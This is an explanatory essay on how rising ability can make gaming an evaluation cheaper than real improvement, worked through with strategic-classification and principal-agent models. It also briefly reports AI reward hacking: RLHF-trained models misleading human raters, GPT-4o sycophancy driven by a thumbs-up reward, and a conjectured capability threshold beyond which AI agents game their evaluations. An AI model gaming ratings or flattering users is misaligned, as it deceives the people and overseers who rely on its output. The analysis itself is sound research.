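# When rising ability makes gaming an evaluation cheaper than real improvement: sharp switches and gradual mixes

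## Two ways to raise a score, and what it means for their costs to cross

A student can raise a test score by studying the material or by cheating, but only studying increases the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Similarly, a language model trained on human ratings can earn higher ratings by giving better answers or by giving answers that look better to raters than they are.

A quick student learns the material in less time and probably also finds it easier to cheat without getting caught. If ability lowers the cost of cheating faster than the cost of studying, there may be a level of ability at which cheating starts to cost less. Whether students below that level study and students above it cheat depends first on which costs one compares, and then on how the costs grow and what is rewarded.

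The AI case has been observed in an experiment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a model toward answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then checked those judgments against the known right answers. RLHF had made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as right (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.

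OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which can favor agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of launch. In both cases ratings and quality diverged, but neither shows how a more capable model would have turned out under the same training.

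### The agent's problem

The evaluator (such as a teacher) sees only a *score*. The agent (the student) gets a *reward* that depends on the score, such as a grade or a place at a university. *Improvement*, written x, is the score gained by raising the quality the evaluator cares about. *Gaming*, written g, is the score gained without raising that quality. The score is x + g, measured from what the agent would get by doing nothing, and the evaluator cannot tell which points came from gaming. The *gaming share* is g/(x + g), so a student who gains ten points, three of them by copying, has a gaming share of 30%.

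Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that telling improvement from gaming is a question of cause and effect. In their terms, an agent improves when its response to a decision rule changes the target itself for the better, and games when its response changes only the prediction. Suppose a software company favors job applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better programmers, an applicant who contributes more is improving. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the same applicant is gaming. Other cases fall in between. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, quote a list of seven kinds of test preparation from Daniel Koretz's book *Measuring Up*, ranging from working more effectively through coaching to cheating. Supporters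 of high-stakes testing want to see only the first three.

*Ability*, written a, is a single number, and a higher value lowers the cost of improvement, of gaming, or of both. Cost can mean hours, money or the risk of punishment; for an AI system it might be computation. The agent's problem is then to

choose x ≥ 0 and g ≥ 0 to maximize R(x + g) − p(a)·c(x) − q(a)·d(g).

Here R(x + g) is the reward for the score. The functions c and d describe how cost grows with the amount of each activity, and the *cost coefficients* p(a) and q(a) scale those costs according to ability. If c(x) = x, every point of improvement has the same cost, p(a). The reward may be open-ended, rising with every further point, or there may be a pass mark, a fixed score that must be reached to earn any reward.

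This setup adds the two costs together, which assumes that studying makes cheating neither easier nor harder. Miller and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails because changing two features together costs less than changing one alone. As a result, a rule based only on a feature with no effect on quality still leads agents to improve. The setup also assumes that the agent is a perfect maximizer, though this need not be literally true of AI models. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which applies the economic theory to AI agents, Wang and Huang (2026) require only that a model behave as if it were maximizing an objective of this general sort.

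The solution turns on *marginal cost*, the cost of one more point given how much the agent has already gained that way. For improvement it is p(a)·c′(x) and for gaming q(a)·d′(g), where the prime denotes the slope. Suppose a student is doing some of each, and the next point would cost less by cheating than by studying. Then the student can study a little less, cheat a little more, keep the same mark and save the difference. The shifting stops when the two marginal costs are equal:

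p(a)·c′(x) = q(a)·d′(g).

Economists call this an *interior solution*. At a *corner solution*, the agent does only one activity because the first point from the other would cost at least as much as the last point from the one it is doing. Wang and Huang's model rules out corner solutions if the marginal return to effort on each task grows without limit as effort on that task approaches zero. Without that condition, the agent may put no effort into some tasks.

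The rule of equal marginal costs gives the cheapest mix when each further point costs more than the one before. If further points get cheaper, the rule can give the most expensive mix, and the agent does better at a corner, where it uses only one of the two methods.

*Comparative statics* is the study of how the best choice changes when one parameter changes. Here the parameter is ability, and the method is to find the best choice at different levels of ability and compare the gaming shares. The result is a gradual mix if the gaming share changes continuously while the agent both games and improves, and a sharp switch if the share jumps at some level of ability. Because the method compares only end states, it can't be used to find how long a student takes to discover cheating, or at what stage of training a model starts to game its ratings. Where the best choice changes smoothly, calculus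 gives its rate of change. Jumps occur where two quite different choices are equally good, so finding them requires comparing the whole payoff of each.

### Where the problem comes from

Economists and computer scientists came to this problem separately. In economics it goes back to multitask agency theory, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The theory deals with workers whose employer can measure some of their duties better than others, such as teachers paid by test scores. In machine learning, early work on spam detection treated the filter and the spammer as pure opponents. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015, published 2016), in *Strategic Classification*, replaced this with a game in which an evaluator announces a rule and applicants then change their features at a cost. Their example is a school that admits students partly on the number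 of books at home, which predicts success well until parents start buying books that nobody reads. Every such change counts as gaming in their model, because the evaluator wants to classify applicants as they originally were. Later models, beginning with Kleinberg and Raghavan's, let agents improve as well as game. According to *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), one lesson of that work is that an evaluator can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, removed the fixed distinction between gaming and improvement. In their model, a change in features raises an applicant's chance of being qualified by as much as the original data would predict, so the same change may or may not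 make the applicant qualified.

Much of this research is about which rule the evaluator should use, given the agent's costs. In the question about rising ability, the rule is fixed and the costs change.

### What "the costs cross" can mean

Someone who says that the costs of studying and cheating cross as ability rises could have any of these in mind:

- **Total costs:** reaching a given score S by improvement alone costs the same as reaching it by gaming alone, or p(a)·c(S) = q(a)·d(S).
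- **Marginal costs:** one more point costs the same either way, or p(a)·c′(x) = q(a)·d′(g).
- **Cost coefficients:** p(a) = q(a). The ability at which this happens is the *crossing point*, a*.

With linear costs, all the definitions of crossing give the same ability. If every point of improvement costs p and every point of gaming costs q, then ten points cost 10p or 10q and one more point costs p or q, so total and marginal costs both cross where p equals q. With nonlinear costs, the crossings can occur at very different abilities.

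Suppose a test has a pass mark of 10 points, and passing is worth more than 100. Improvement costs 10 per point. Gaining g points by gaming costs q·g²/2, so each further point is harder to get than the last, just as copying a whole test is harder to hide than copying a few answers. For simplicity, assume that higher ability lowers q but doesn't change the cost of improvement. The marginal cost of gaming is q·g, so the student cheats until q·g reaches 10 or cheating has supplied all 10 points, and earns any remaining points by studying.

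| q (falls as ability rises) | Cost of studying only | Cost of cheating only | Cheapest mix (points studied / cheated) | Cost of that mix | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 9.5 / 0.5 | 97.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | 9 / 1 | 95 | 10% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 87.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 5 / 5 | 75 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 100 | 62.5 | 2 / 8 | 60 | 80% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 / 10 | 50 | 100% |

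The total costs cross at q = 2, but students' behavior doesn't jump there. The share of points they get by cheating rises gradually with ability, from just under half slightly below that level to just over half slightly above it. Each total is the cost of using only one method, which no student near that level would do, because getting half the points each way costs 75, less than either total. Students respond to the cost of the next point, which changes smoothly with ability.

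Total costs do decide whether an agent games or improves when it cannot mix the two. In one model from *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022), each agent has a list of separate actions that would get it accepted, only some of which would make it truly qualified. The agent takes the lowest-cost action, provided that it costs less than acceptance is worth. If the student from the table faced the same costs as before but had to either write a whole essay or buy one, with no option of doing some of each, the gaming share would go from zero to 100% as q fell past 2.

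Equal marginal costs, by contrast, need not mark any particular level of ability. In every row of the table, the next point costs 10 by either route because the student has found the best mix. Behavior changes when the equality holds at an edge, where the student uses only one route. Gaming begins when its first point costs as little as the last point of improvement, and improvement ends when the last point of gaming needed to pass costs as little as the first point of improvement. In the table, improvement ends at q = 1, but gaming has no such starting point because the first bit of cheating costs almost nothing at any ability. Wang and Huang use a marginal condition at an edge to define the capability threshold that they conjecture for AI agents.

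The remaining option is to compare the coefficients. They are equal at q = 10, where the student still earns nine points out of ten by studying. Where they are equal also depends on the units. If we measure the score in blocks of ten points, the coefficient of improvement becomes 100 and that of gaming becomes 100q, which moves the crossing from q = 10 to q = 1 without changing anything about the student. So a* has a clear meaning only if the two costs grow in the same way, meaning that c and d are the same function. Then p(a) = q(a) implies that the totals are equal at every score, but it still doesn't imply a switch. If both costs grow with the square of the amount, an agent at a* gets half its points each way, and an agent just past a*, for whom gaming is slightly cheaper, gets only slightly more than half by gaming.

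## How ability lowers each cost, and whether the costs cross at all

If the costs of improvement and gaming grow in the same way, comparing p(a) with q(a) shows which has the lower cost for an agent of ability a. Higher ability can lower both costs without making them cross. Suppose studying costs one student 10 per point and cheating costs 20. For a student twice as able, the costs are 5 and 10, and for one four times as able, they are 2.5 and 5. The gap shrinks from 10 to 2.5, but cheating still costs twice as much as studying.

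Ability in this example is *neutral*, meaning it lowers both costs in the same proportion, so the ratio q/p stays the same. Ability is *biased* toward gaming if it lowers the cost of gaming by a larger proportion than the cost of improvement, and biased toward improvement if the reverse is true. The costs can cross only if ability is biased, because q/p has to pass through 1 and neutral ability never changes it.

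Even when ability is biased toward gaming, lowering its cost by a larger proportion than the cost of improvement, gaming may never become the cheaper option. Suppose that at ability a, improvement costs p = 1/a and gaming costs q = 1/a + 1/a², so that q/p = 1 + 1/a. Gaming then costs twice as much as improvement at an ability of 1, 10% more at 10 and 1% more at 100. The ratio keeps falling as ability rises but stays above 1, so the costs never cross.

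### Power-law costs

*Power laws* are the simplest way to give ability a constant bias:

p(a) = p0·a^(−m) and q(a) = q0·a^(−n).

Here p0 and q0 are the costs at an ability of 1, and the exponents m and n describe how quickly the costs fall. A 1% rise in ability lowers the cost of improvement by about m% and the cost of gaming by about n%. Setting the two costs equal gives a^(n−m) = q0/p0, so the crossing point is

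a* = (q0/p0)^(1/(n−m)).

On a graph with logarithmic scales, each cost is a straight line, and two lines with different slopes meet exactly once, at a*. If n is larger than m, gaming is cheaper above a*. If m is larger than n, gaming is cheaper below a*, so less able agents have the stronger reason to game. If m equals n, the lines are parallel and never cross, unless p0 and q0 are also equal, in which case they coincide.

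For a running example with invented numbers, let the cost of improvement be p = 1/a and the cost of gaming be q = 4/a². At a = 1, gaming costs four times as much as improvement, but its cost falls twice as fast in percentage terms as ability rises. The formula gives a* = 4^(1/(2−1)) = 4. The last two columns of the table add a minimum cost of gaming, explained below.

| Ability | Cost of improvement, 1/a | Cost of gaming, 4/a² | Cheaper | Cost of gaming with a floor, 0.05 + 4/a² | Cheaper |
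|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Improvement | 4.05 | Improvement |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Improvement | 1.05 | Improvement |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal | 0.30 | Improvement |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | Gaming | 0.1125 | Gaming |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | Gaming | 0.0656 | Improvement |

Power laws with different exponents always cross somewhere, but possibly at an ability that no agent has. If gaming initially costs four times as much as real improvement, the costs cross at an ability of 4 when the exponents differ by 1, at 16 when they differ by 0.5, and at about a million when they differ by 0.1. A small difference between the exponents also makes the crossing hard to predict. If the initial cost ratio is 5 instead of 4, the crossing moves from 4 to 5 when the exponents differ by 1, but from about one million to almost ten million when they differ by 0.1.

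The value of a* also depends on how we measure ability. If we square everyone's ability score, both exponents halve and the crossing in the running example moves from 4 to 16, but the same student is still at the crossing. Which exponent is larger doesn't depend on the scale, so it is more useful to know than a*.

### Why the costs might cross twice

Some costs of gaming may not fall with ability. Suppose each point gained by gaming carries a 1% chance of a punishment that costs 5, regardless of ability. That adds an expected cost of 0.05 per point, so the cost of gaming becomes q = 0.05 + 4/a².

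Setting this equal to 1/a and multiplying by a² gives 0.05a² − a + 4 = 0. The equation has two solutions, at abilities of about 5.5 and 14.5, and gaming is cheaper only between them. Below that range, the student isn't good enough at cheating. Above it, studying takes so little effort that the risk of punishment outweighs any effort saved by cheating.

The costs can cross twice because which one falls faster, in percentage terms, changes as ability rises. The cost of gaming falls faster until the floor makes up half of it, at an ability of about 8.9. After that, the cost of improvement falls faster. Gaming therefore has its greatest proportional advantage at that ability, where it is only about 11% cheaper than improvement. If the floor were raised from 0.05 to 0.0625, the costs would touch at a single point, and with any higher floor gaming would never be cheaper.

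Improvement can have a floor too, since even a very quick student needs some time to read the textbook. In this example, only the difference between the floors matters. If improvement has the same floor as gaming, the floors cancel out and the costs cross once, at ability 4. If improvement has the higher floor, the costs also cross once, but at a lower ability. At very high ability, the activity with the lower floor has the lower cost, whatever the values of m and n. An evaluator worried about very able agents may therefore do better to raise the part of the cost of gaming that skill can't reduce.

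### What published models assume about ability

Researchers have mostly used models of gaming and improvement to look for good evaluation rules, and few set out to study ability. Even so, a model's assumptions about how agents differ determine whether the costs can cross.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each agent has a budget of effort to divide among actions such as studying and cheating. A student with a larger budget can do more of both, but an hour of cheating still replaces the same amount of studying on a test. They point out that an agent with a fixed cost per unit of effort behaves just like an agent with some budget and no such cost. A larger budget is therefore like a lower cost for every kind of effort, which is neutral ability. Wang and Huang also treat an AI agent's capability as a budget, and the functions that turn its effort into quality don't change as the budget grows,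 so ability is neutral in their basic model too.

Ability can also mean starting closer to the cutoff. In the linear model of Ahmadi and colleagues, a strong loan applicant needs fewer points than a weak one, but changing a given feature costs both the same per unit. If a gaming action raises the score most per unit of cost, it does so for every agent, so the costs of gaming and improvement don't cross. They can cross in the other model, where each agent has its own cost for each action.

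Some models assume that the costs never cross. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) give gaming a lower unit cost than improvement for every agent, which they call a "common assumption". They made the same assumption in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*. But their agents face a series of tests, and only real skill lasts from one test to the next. Let c⁺ be the cost of a point of improvement. If a fraction γ of the point survives until the next test, the agent saves γc⁺ then. A saving at the next test is worth a fraction β of the same saving today, so the long-run cost of the point is (1 − βγ)c⁺.

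Suppose improvement costs 2, gaming costs 1, the agent keeps 80% of its skill between tests and β is 0.9. The long-run cost of improvement is then 0.56, well below the cost of gaming. Huang and colleagues prove that an agent never improves if the long-run cost of improvement is above the cost of gaming. If it is below, the agent's choice depends on where the evaluator sets the pass marks. Huang and colleagues don't link patience (β) or skill retention to ability, but if abler agents keep more of their skill, the long-run costs could cross even though the immediate costs never do.

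#### Gaming that costs some groups less

The cost of gaming can also depend on things that have little to do with ability. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study two social groups, one of which always faces at least as high a cost as the other for the same increase in score. Their main example is preparation for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Courses and repeat attempts cost money, and the same fee is a greater sacrifice for a poorer family. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such courses also teach some content, but treat the resulting gain in score as gaming.

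In a simple example, scores run from 0 to 1, applicants with a true score of at least 0.5 are qualified, and admission is worth 1. If a full point of gaming costs the advantaged group 5 and the disadvantaged group 10, gaming is worthwhile up to 0.2 points for the advantaged group and 0.1 for the disadvantaged group. A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore admit only the qualified applicants, and all of them, from the advantaged group, and a cutoff of 0.6 would do the same for the disadvantaged group. A college that must use one cutoff for everyone might choose 0.65, which would admit unqualified advantaged applicants with true scores between 0.45 and 0.5 and reject qualified disadvantaged applicants with true scores between 0.5 and 0.55.

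Hu and colleagues prove that the errors go in these directions whenever the evaluator chooses a sensible cutoff between the two. Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's gaming can reduce the errors, but Hu and colleagues also find cases where the evaluator's new rule benefits only the evaluator and leaves both groups worse off.

All effort in their model is gaming, so there is no cost of improvement to compare with the cost of gaming. Adding one shows how social differences can change the ability at which gaming becomes cheaper. In the running example, suppose cheating costs wealthier students half as much, or 2/a² per point. Their costs cross at an ability of 2, while other students' costs still cross at 4. At an ability of 3, studying costs either student 0.33 per point, but cheating costs the wealthier student 0.22 and the other 0.44, so only the wealthier student has a reason to cheat.

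#### Improvement that works better for the qualified

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model applicants who can do nothing, game or improve, with uncertain effects on their scores. Improvement costs at least as much as gaming but tends to raise the score further. For part of their analysis, they also assume that gaming has the same cost and effect for qualified and unqualified applicants, while improvement tends to raise the scores of the qualified more. In their example, using generative AI to do basic homework works equally well however much a student knows, but an hour of studying does more for a student with a strong background.

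These assumptions allow a crossing in which gaming is cheaper for the less able. Say a study session costs 12 and adds an average of four points for a poorly prepared student and six for a well prepared one. That is 3 per point for the first student and 2 for the second. If getting answers from a chatbot costs 5 and adds two points for either student, gaming costs both of them 2.5 per point. It is the cheaper route for the poorly prepared student and the more expensive one for the other. (In the model itself, applicants also consider their chance of passing, so the cost per point doesn't settle what they do.)

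#### Gaming ability as a separate trait

A single number for ability may be too simple. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives each agent two traits: a "natural action", which it would take if nobody were judging it, and a gaming ability, which lowers the cost of going beyond that action. Stronger incentives to game make the agent's behavior reveal more about its gaming ability and less about its natural action.

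The two traits can be positively or negatively correlated. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation among students, because a more privileged background helps with both school preparation and test-taking resources. They find a negative correlation plausible among online sellers, since a seller unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews may also skimp on product quality. In their 2020 slides on the paper, they explain that gaming ability can include willingness to cheat as well as skill at it. If better sellers are also more reluctant to cheat, the cost of gaming rises with quality, and n is negative.

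With two traits, the costs do not cross at the same ability for everyone. Two sellers with equally good products can face very different costs of gaming, so m and n describe only the average tendency. The table expresses all these assumptions in terms of m and n where possible.

| Model | How agents differ | What happens to the costs | What this implies for m and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | Budget of effort | Both fall together | m = n |
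| Wang and Huang, basic model | Budget of effort | Both fall together | m = n |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, linear model | Starting point | Prices are the same for everyone | m = n = 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Starting skill | Gaming always has the lower immediate cost | m = n = 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Social group | The advantaged group pays less to game | No cost of improvement; q0 differs by group |
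| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | Qualified or unqualified | Improvement is more effective for the qualified; gaming is equally effective for all | m > n = 0 |
| Frankel and Kartik | Natural action and gaming ability | Gaming gets cheaper with gaming ability | No cost of improvement; n can be positive or negative |

### Which way is ability biased?

Skill at a task also helps in faking it. A student who knows what a good essay looks like can disguise a copied one better, and a good programmer is better placed to write code that passes the tests without doing the job. The correlation that Frankel and Kartik expect among students fits this. These points support the claim that n is positive, but gaming becomes the cheaper option as ability rises only if n is also larger than m. If being 1% more able cuts the cost of cheating by 1% and the cost of studying by 1.5%, both get easier as ability rises,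 but studying does so faster, so the student has less reason to cheat.

Frankel and Kartik attribute the correlation among students to background, which further weakens it as evidence. If wealth pays for both good schooling and test preparation, well-schooled students will be better at gaming on average, but teaching a student more wouldn't make gaming easier for that student. Comparing students could then suggest a large n even when n for any one student is close to zero.

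The opposite argument is that skill makes honest work easy. A fluent French speaker has little to gain from cheating on a beginners' French test. This argument requires m to be larger than n, which is easiest to defend when anyone can game equally well and n is zero, as in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's homework example. It is less convincing for harder work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a research paper may need a lot of expertise to notice the mistakes that would reveal the cheating, and then n is no longer zero. So the bias may differ between tasks, even for the same student.

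A third argument is that if agents become more able and the people or systems judging them don't, fooling the judges should get easier. Wang and Huang give a reason to expect this with AI agents that use tools. Connecting each new tool takes about the same work, but testing how it interacts with all the earlier tools takes more work each time. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of tools roughly quadruples the pairs to check. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, a smaller share of what the agent does gets checked.

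To extend their argument from tools to capability in general, Wang and Huang assume that evaluation coverage, the number of aspects of quality the evaluator effectively measures, doesn't rise as the agent becomes more capable. They reason that more capable agents produce more complex work, which is harder to judge. They call the assumption "plausible but not undeniable", and their conjecture about a capability threshold depends on it. But the assumption also holds if coverage stays the same, in which case their basic model remains neutral. Even falling coverage shows only that there are more opportunities to game, whereas a bias toward gaming requires the cost of gaming to fall proportionally faster than the cost of improvement.

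An evaluator can keep the costs from crossing even if its skill grows more slowly than the agent's ability. Suppose the cost of gaming in the running example depends on the agent's ability relative to the evaluator's skill e, so that q = 4/(a/e)². If e stays at 1, the costs cross at a = 4 as before. If e grows as the fourth root of a, q becomes 4/a^1.5 and the costs cross at a = 16. If e grows as the square root of a, q becomes 4/a, n equals m, and the costs never cross. The evaluator then needs to become only ten times as skilled while the agent becomes a hundred times as able. This slower growth is enough because ability also lowers the cost of real improvement, so the evaluator doesn't have to cancel out the agent's whole gain. If ability did not lower that cost (m = 0), the evaluator would have to match the agent's progress in full.

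## Linear costs and freely movable effort: the sharp switch

When each point costs one fixed amount to get by improving and another to get by gaming, an agent gets all its points from whichever method costs less. In the running example, studying costs 1/a per point and cheating costs 4/a². A student of ability 3.9 only studies, because 10 points cost 2.56 by studying and 2.63 by cheating. At an ability of 4.1, the costs are 2.44 and 2.38, so the student only cheats. The gaming share therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 4, where 10 points cost 2.50 by studying, by cheating or by any mixture of the two.

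The effort needed to gain the 10 points doesn't jump when the student's behavior does. Just above an ability of 4, cheating saves very little effort, so even a mild dislike of it can postpone the switch. A student who counts each cheated point as taking 10% more effort than it does will switch at an ability of 4.4 instead of 4, but just as abruptly.

The reward affects how many points the student wants, not which method takes less effort, but a small reward can hide the switch from studying to cheating. Suppose the pass mark is 10 points. If passing is worth 5, students start studying at an ability of 2 and switch to cheating at 4. If passing is worth only 2, nobody tries until an ability of about 4.5, and by then cheating already takes less effort. A teacher would see students go straight from doing nothing to cheating.

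A limit on gaming makes the jump smaller. If students can earn only 6 of the 10 points by copying, those past the crossing copy for those 6 and study for the other 4, so the gaming share jumps from 0 to 60%.

The same logic holds with more than two methods. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models an agent who must reach a cutoff and can change many features, some of which affect others. For example, a patient trying to lower a heart-risk score could take medication for cholesterol or improve their diet, which also lowers cholesterol. If cost is proportional to effort, it is optimal for the patient to change only the feature that improves the score most per unit of cost, counting its effects on other features. If each feature has its own cost, which rises more steeply as effort increases, the patient changes every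 feature that helps.

Uncertainty can lead agents to mix methods even when costs are linear. Efthymiou and colleagues show this for agents who don't know exactly how the evaluator weighs each feature and want to be fairly sure of passing. Suppose two methods each cost 1 per unit of effort and add 1 point per unit on average. The gains per unit are independent across methods, with a standard deviation of 0.25. An agent who wants to be about 98% sure of gaining a point has to allow for a result two standard deviations below average. Using one method takes 2 units of effort, because each unit can be relied on for only half a point. Splitting the effort equally takes about 1.55 units, because a poor result from one method is often offset by a better result from the other. If one method were slightly cheaper, the agent would put more effort into it but still use the other.

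### When only total effort gets more expensive

Tiredness alone doesn't lead people to mix gaming with real improvement, as a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom shows. This matters because the argument assumes that work doesn't get harder as the hours add up, which might seem unrealistic when a tenth hour is harder than the first.

In their model, a worker spends t1 hours on one activity and t2 on another, at a cost of C(t1 + t2). The cost depends only on the total, and C is strictly convex, meaning that each further hour costs more than the one before. Let the activities pay w1 and w2 per hour. The worker then maximizes

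w1·t1 + w2·t2 − C(t1 + t2).

Suppose w1 is higher than w2 and the worker is spending some time on the second activity. Moving an hour from the second to the first leaves total hours unchanged, so the cost stays the same, but pay rises by w1 − w2. The worker gains from every such move until t2 is zero. The worker then chooses t1 so that the cost of the last hour equals its pay, C′(t1) = w1. Doing both activities can be optimal only if w1 = w2.

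In the running example, suppose each point adds 1 to a student's payoff and T hours of work subtract T²/2. A student of ability a earns a points per hour by studying and a²/4 points per hour by cheating.

| Ability | Points per hour of studying | Points per hour of cheating | Hours worked | Points gained | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 9 | 0% |
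| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 39 | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 100% |

The rising cost of effort keeps the student's hours finite, but the switch is as sharp as before and happens at the same ability. An hour of cheating tires the student, which raises the cost of the next hour of cheating and the next hour of studying by the same amount. The student would mix the two only if cheating raised the cost of further cheating by more than it raised the cost of studying. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general cost function allows for that, but C(t1 + t2) doesn't.

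Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a more extreme case, in which the employer can't measure one of the activities and so pays nothing for it. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without incentives and, within that amount, don't mind how they divide their time. A building contractor on a fixed fee will give some attention to courtesy and detail if the homeowner asks. Once the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor attends only to speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract has no bonus. This switch comes from a change in pay, with ability held constant.

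Holmstrom and Milgrom see a similar pattern in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Managers on commission might neglect upkeep, whereas franchisees would bear the cost of such neglect themselves. This fits the model, although it doesn't show that managers' attention would shift completely.

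An evaluator could prevent gaming in the same way, by attaching no reward to the score, but agents would then improve only as much as they are willing to without a reward. If grades were removed, students who wouldn't study without them would have no reason to cheat, but they still wouldn't study.

### When studying raises several scores at once

So far, studying and cheating have added to a single score. Teachers usually combine several scores, and then studying can be a student's better choice even if cheating is the easiest way to raise each score on its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when this is possible.

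In their model, an agent divides a budget of effort, B, among a number of *actions*. The evaluator can't see the actions, only *features* such as a test score and a homework score. A *conversion rate* α_ji describes how much one unit of effort on action j contributes to feature i. If e_j is the effort spent on action j, the value of the feature is

F_i = f_i(α_1i·e_1 + α_2i·e_2 + …),

where f_i always increases but may level off, so that going from 90% to 100% can take more work than going from 50% to 60%. Finally, the evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a grade, and the agent chooses the efforts that give the highest grade.

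Kleinberg and Raghavan consider every *monotone* rule. Under these rules, raising a feature never lowers the grade, and there is always at least one feature whose increase would raise it. The agent therefore uses all of its effort. The simplest monotone rules are *linear*, such as a grade that is 60% test and 40% homework.

In the classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 to both the test score and the homework score, while a unit of either kind of cheating adds 3 to one score and nothing to the other. Cheating is then the most efficient way to raise either score alone. But if the two scores count equally, a unit of studying adds 4 to the total and a unit of cheating adds only 3, so the student studies.

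#### The test for whether any rule can work

To find out whether some rule can induce an action, Kleinberg and Raghavan ask how cheaply the agent could replace it. The *substitutability* of action j, written κ_j, is the least effort that can replace one unit of it without lowering any feature:

κ_j = the minimum of y_1 + y_2 + …, subject to α_1i·y_1 + α_2i·y_2 + … ≥ α_ji for every feature i, with no y below zero.

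Here y_k is the replacement effort spent on action k. This is a *linear program*: it minimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints, and computers can solve it quickly. The minimum is at most 1, because the agent can always replace a unit of an action with itself.

In the classroom example, replacing one unit of studying with cheating takes 2/3 of a unit on the test and 2/3 on the homework, for a total of 4/3, which is more than the unit it replaces. Replacing only part of the studying doesn't help either, so κ is 1.

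Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in their Lemma 6 that no monotone rule can get the agent to put any effort into action j when κ_j is below 1. An agent that put effort into j could make the replacement, keep every feature at least as high, and use the leftover effort to raise its grade, so its original choice can't have been the best one.

Lemma 7 shows that when κ_j = 1, some linear rule makes it optimal for the agent to spend its entire budget on action j. The proof uses the fact that every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to choose feature weights that make a unit of action j worth as much as possible, with no action worth more than 1 per unit. Since the two problems have the same optimal value, κ_j = 1 guarantees that some weights make action j worth 1 per unit and no other action worth more. If the features level off, the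 evaluator adjusts each weight for how steeply its feature is still rising when the agent does only action j.

Theorem 3 extends this to combinations of actions. If any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, linear rules can induce that division and every other division that uses only those actions. This is because a combination fails only if the agent can replace some mixture of its actions with one that takes less effort. Whether such a replacement exists depends on which actions the agent uses, not on how much of each. Dropping an action can't create a new replacement, so smaller combinations also work.

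"Induce" has a weak meaning here, since the agent may have other choices that are equally good. With linear features, a student will combine studying and cheating only when both add the same amount to the grade, and would then be just as happy doing either alone.

#### Raising the cheating rates

Suppose both kinds of cheating become more productive, each adding c to its score, while studying still adds 2 to each score. Replacing a unit of studying then takes 2/c units of each kind of cheating, or 4/c in total, which is at least 1 when c is at most 4. When c is above 4, no monotone rule induces any studying. If c is 5, for example, the student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each kind of cheating and have 12 minutes left over.

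The teacher loses all room for error in choosing the weights before that point. With linear features and a cheating rate of 3, the teacher can give homework anywhere from half to twice the weight of the test. At 3.5 the range narrows to between 0.75 and 1.33 times the test's weight, and at 4 only equal weights work.

With equal weights, the student goes from only studying to only cheating as c passes 4. This switch can stay sharp even with diminishing returns, for example when both scores level off in the same way. A student who only studies scores equally on both, so further gains are equally hard on each, and an extra hour of studying still beats an extra hour of cheating whenever c is below 4. Above 4, Lemma 6 rules out studying. The leveling off makes no difference because it applies to the whole score, whether it came from studying or cheating.

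### Why a larger budget can still lead to cheating

The formula for substitutability doesn't include the budget B. As Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, whether a teacher can induce studying depends only on how the conversion rates compare.

A larger budget is a form of neutral ability, so it has the same effect as raising every conversion rate in the same proportion. Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, use this fact to simplify their model by giving every agent a budget of 1 and treating differences in budget as differences in rates. Unlike neutral ability, biased ability affects κ. For example, if a student of ability a adds 2a to each of two scores with a unit of studying, and 3a² to one of them with a unit of cheating, a teacher can induce studying only up to a = 4/3, where the total of 4a from studying equals the 3a² from cheating.

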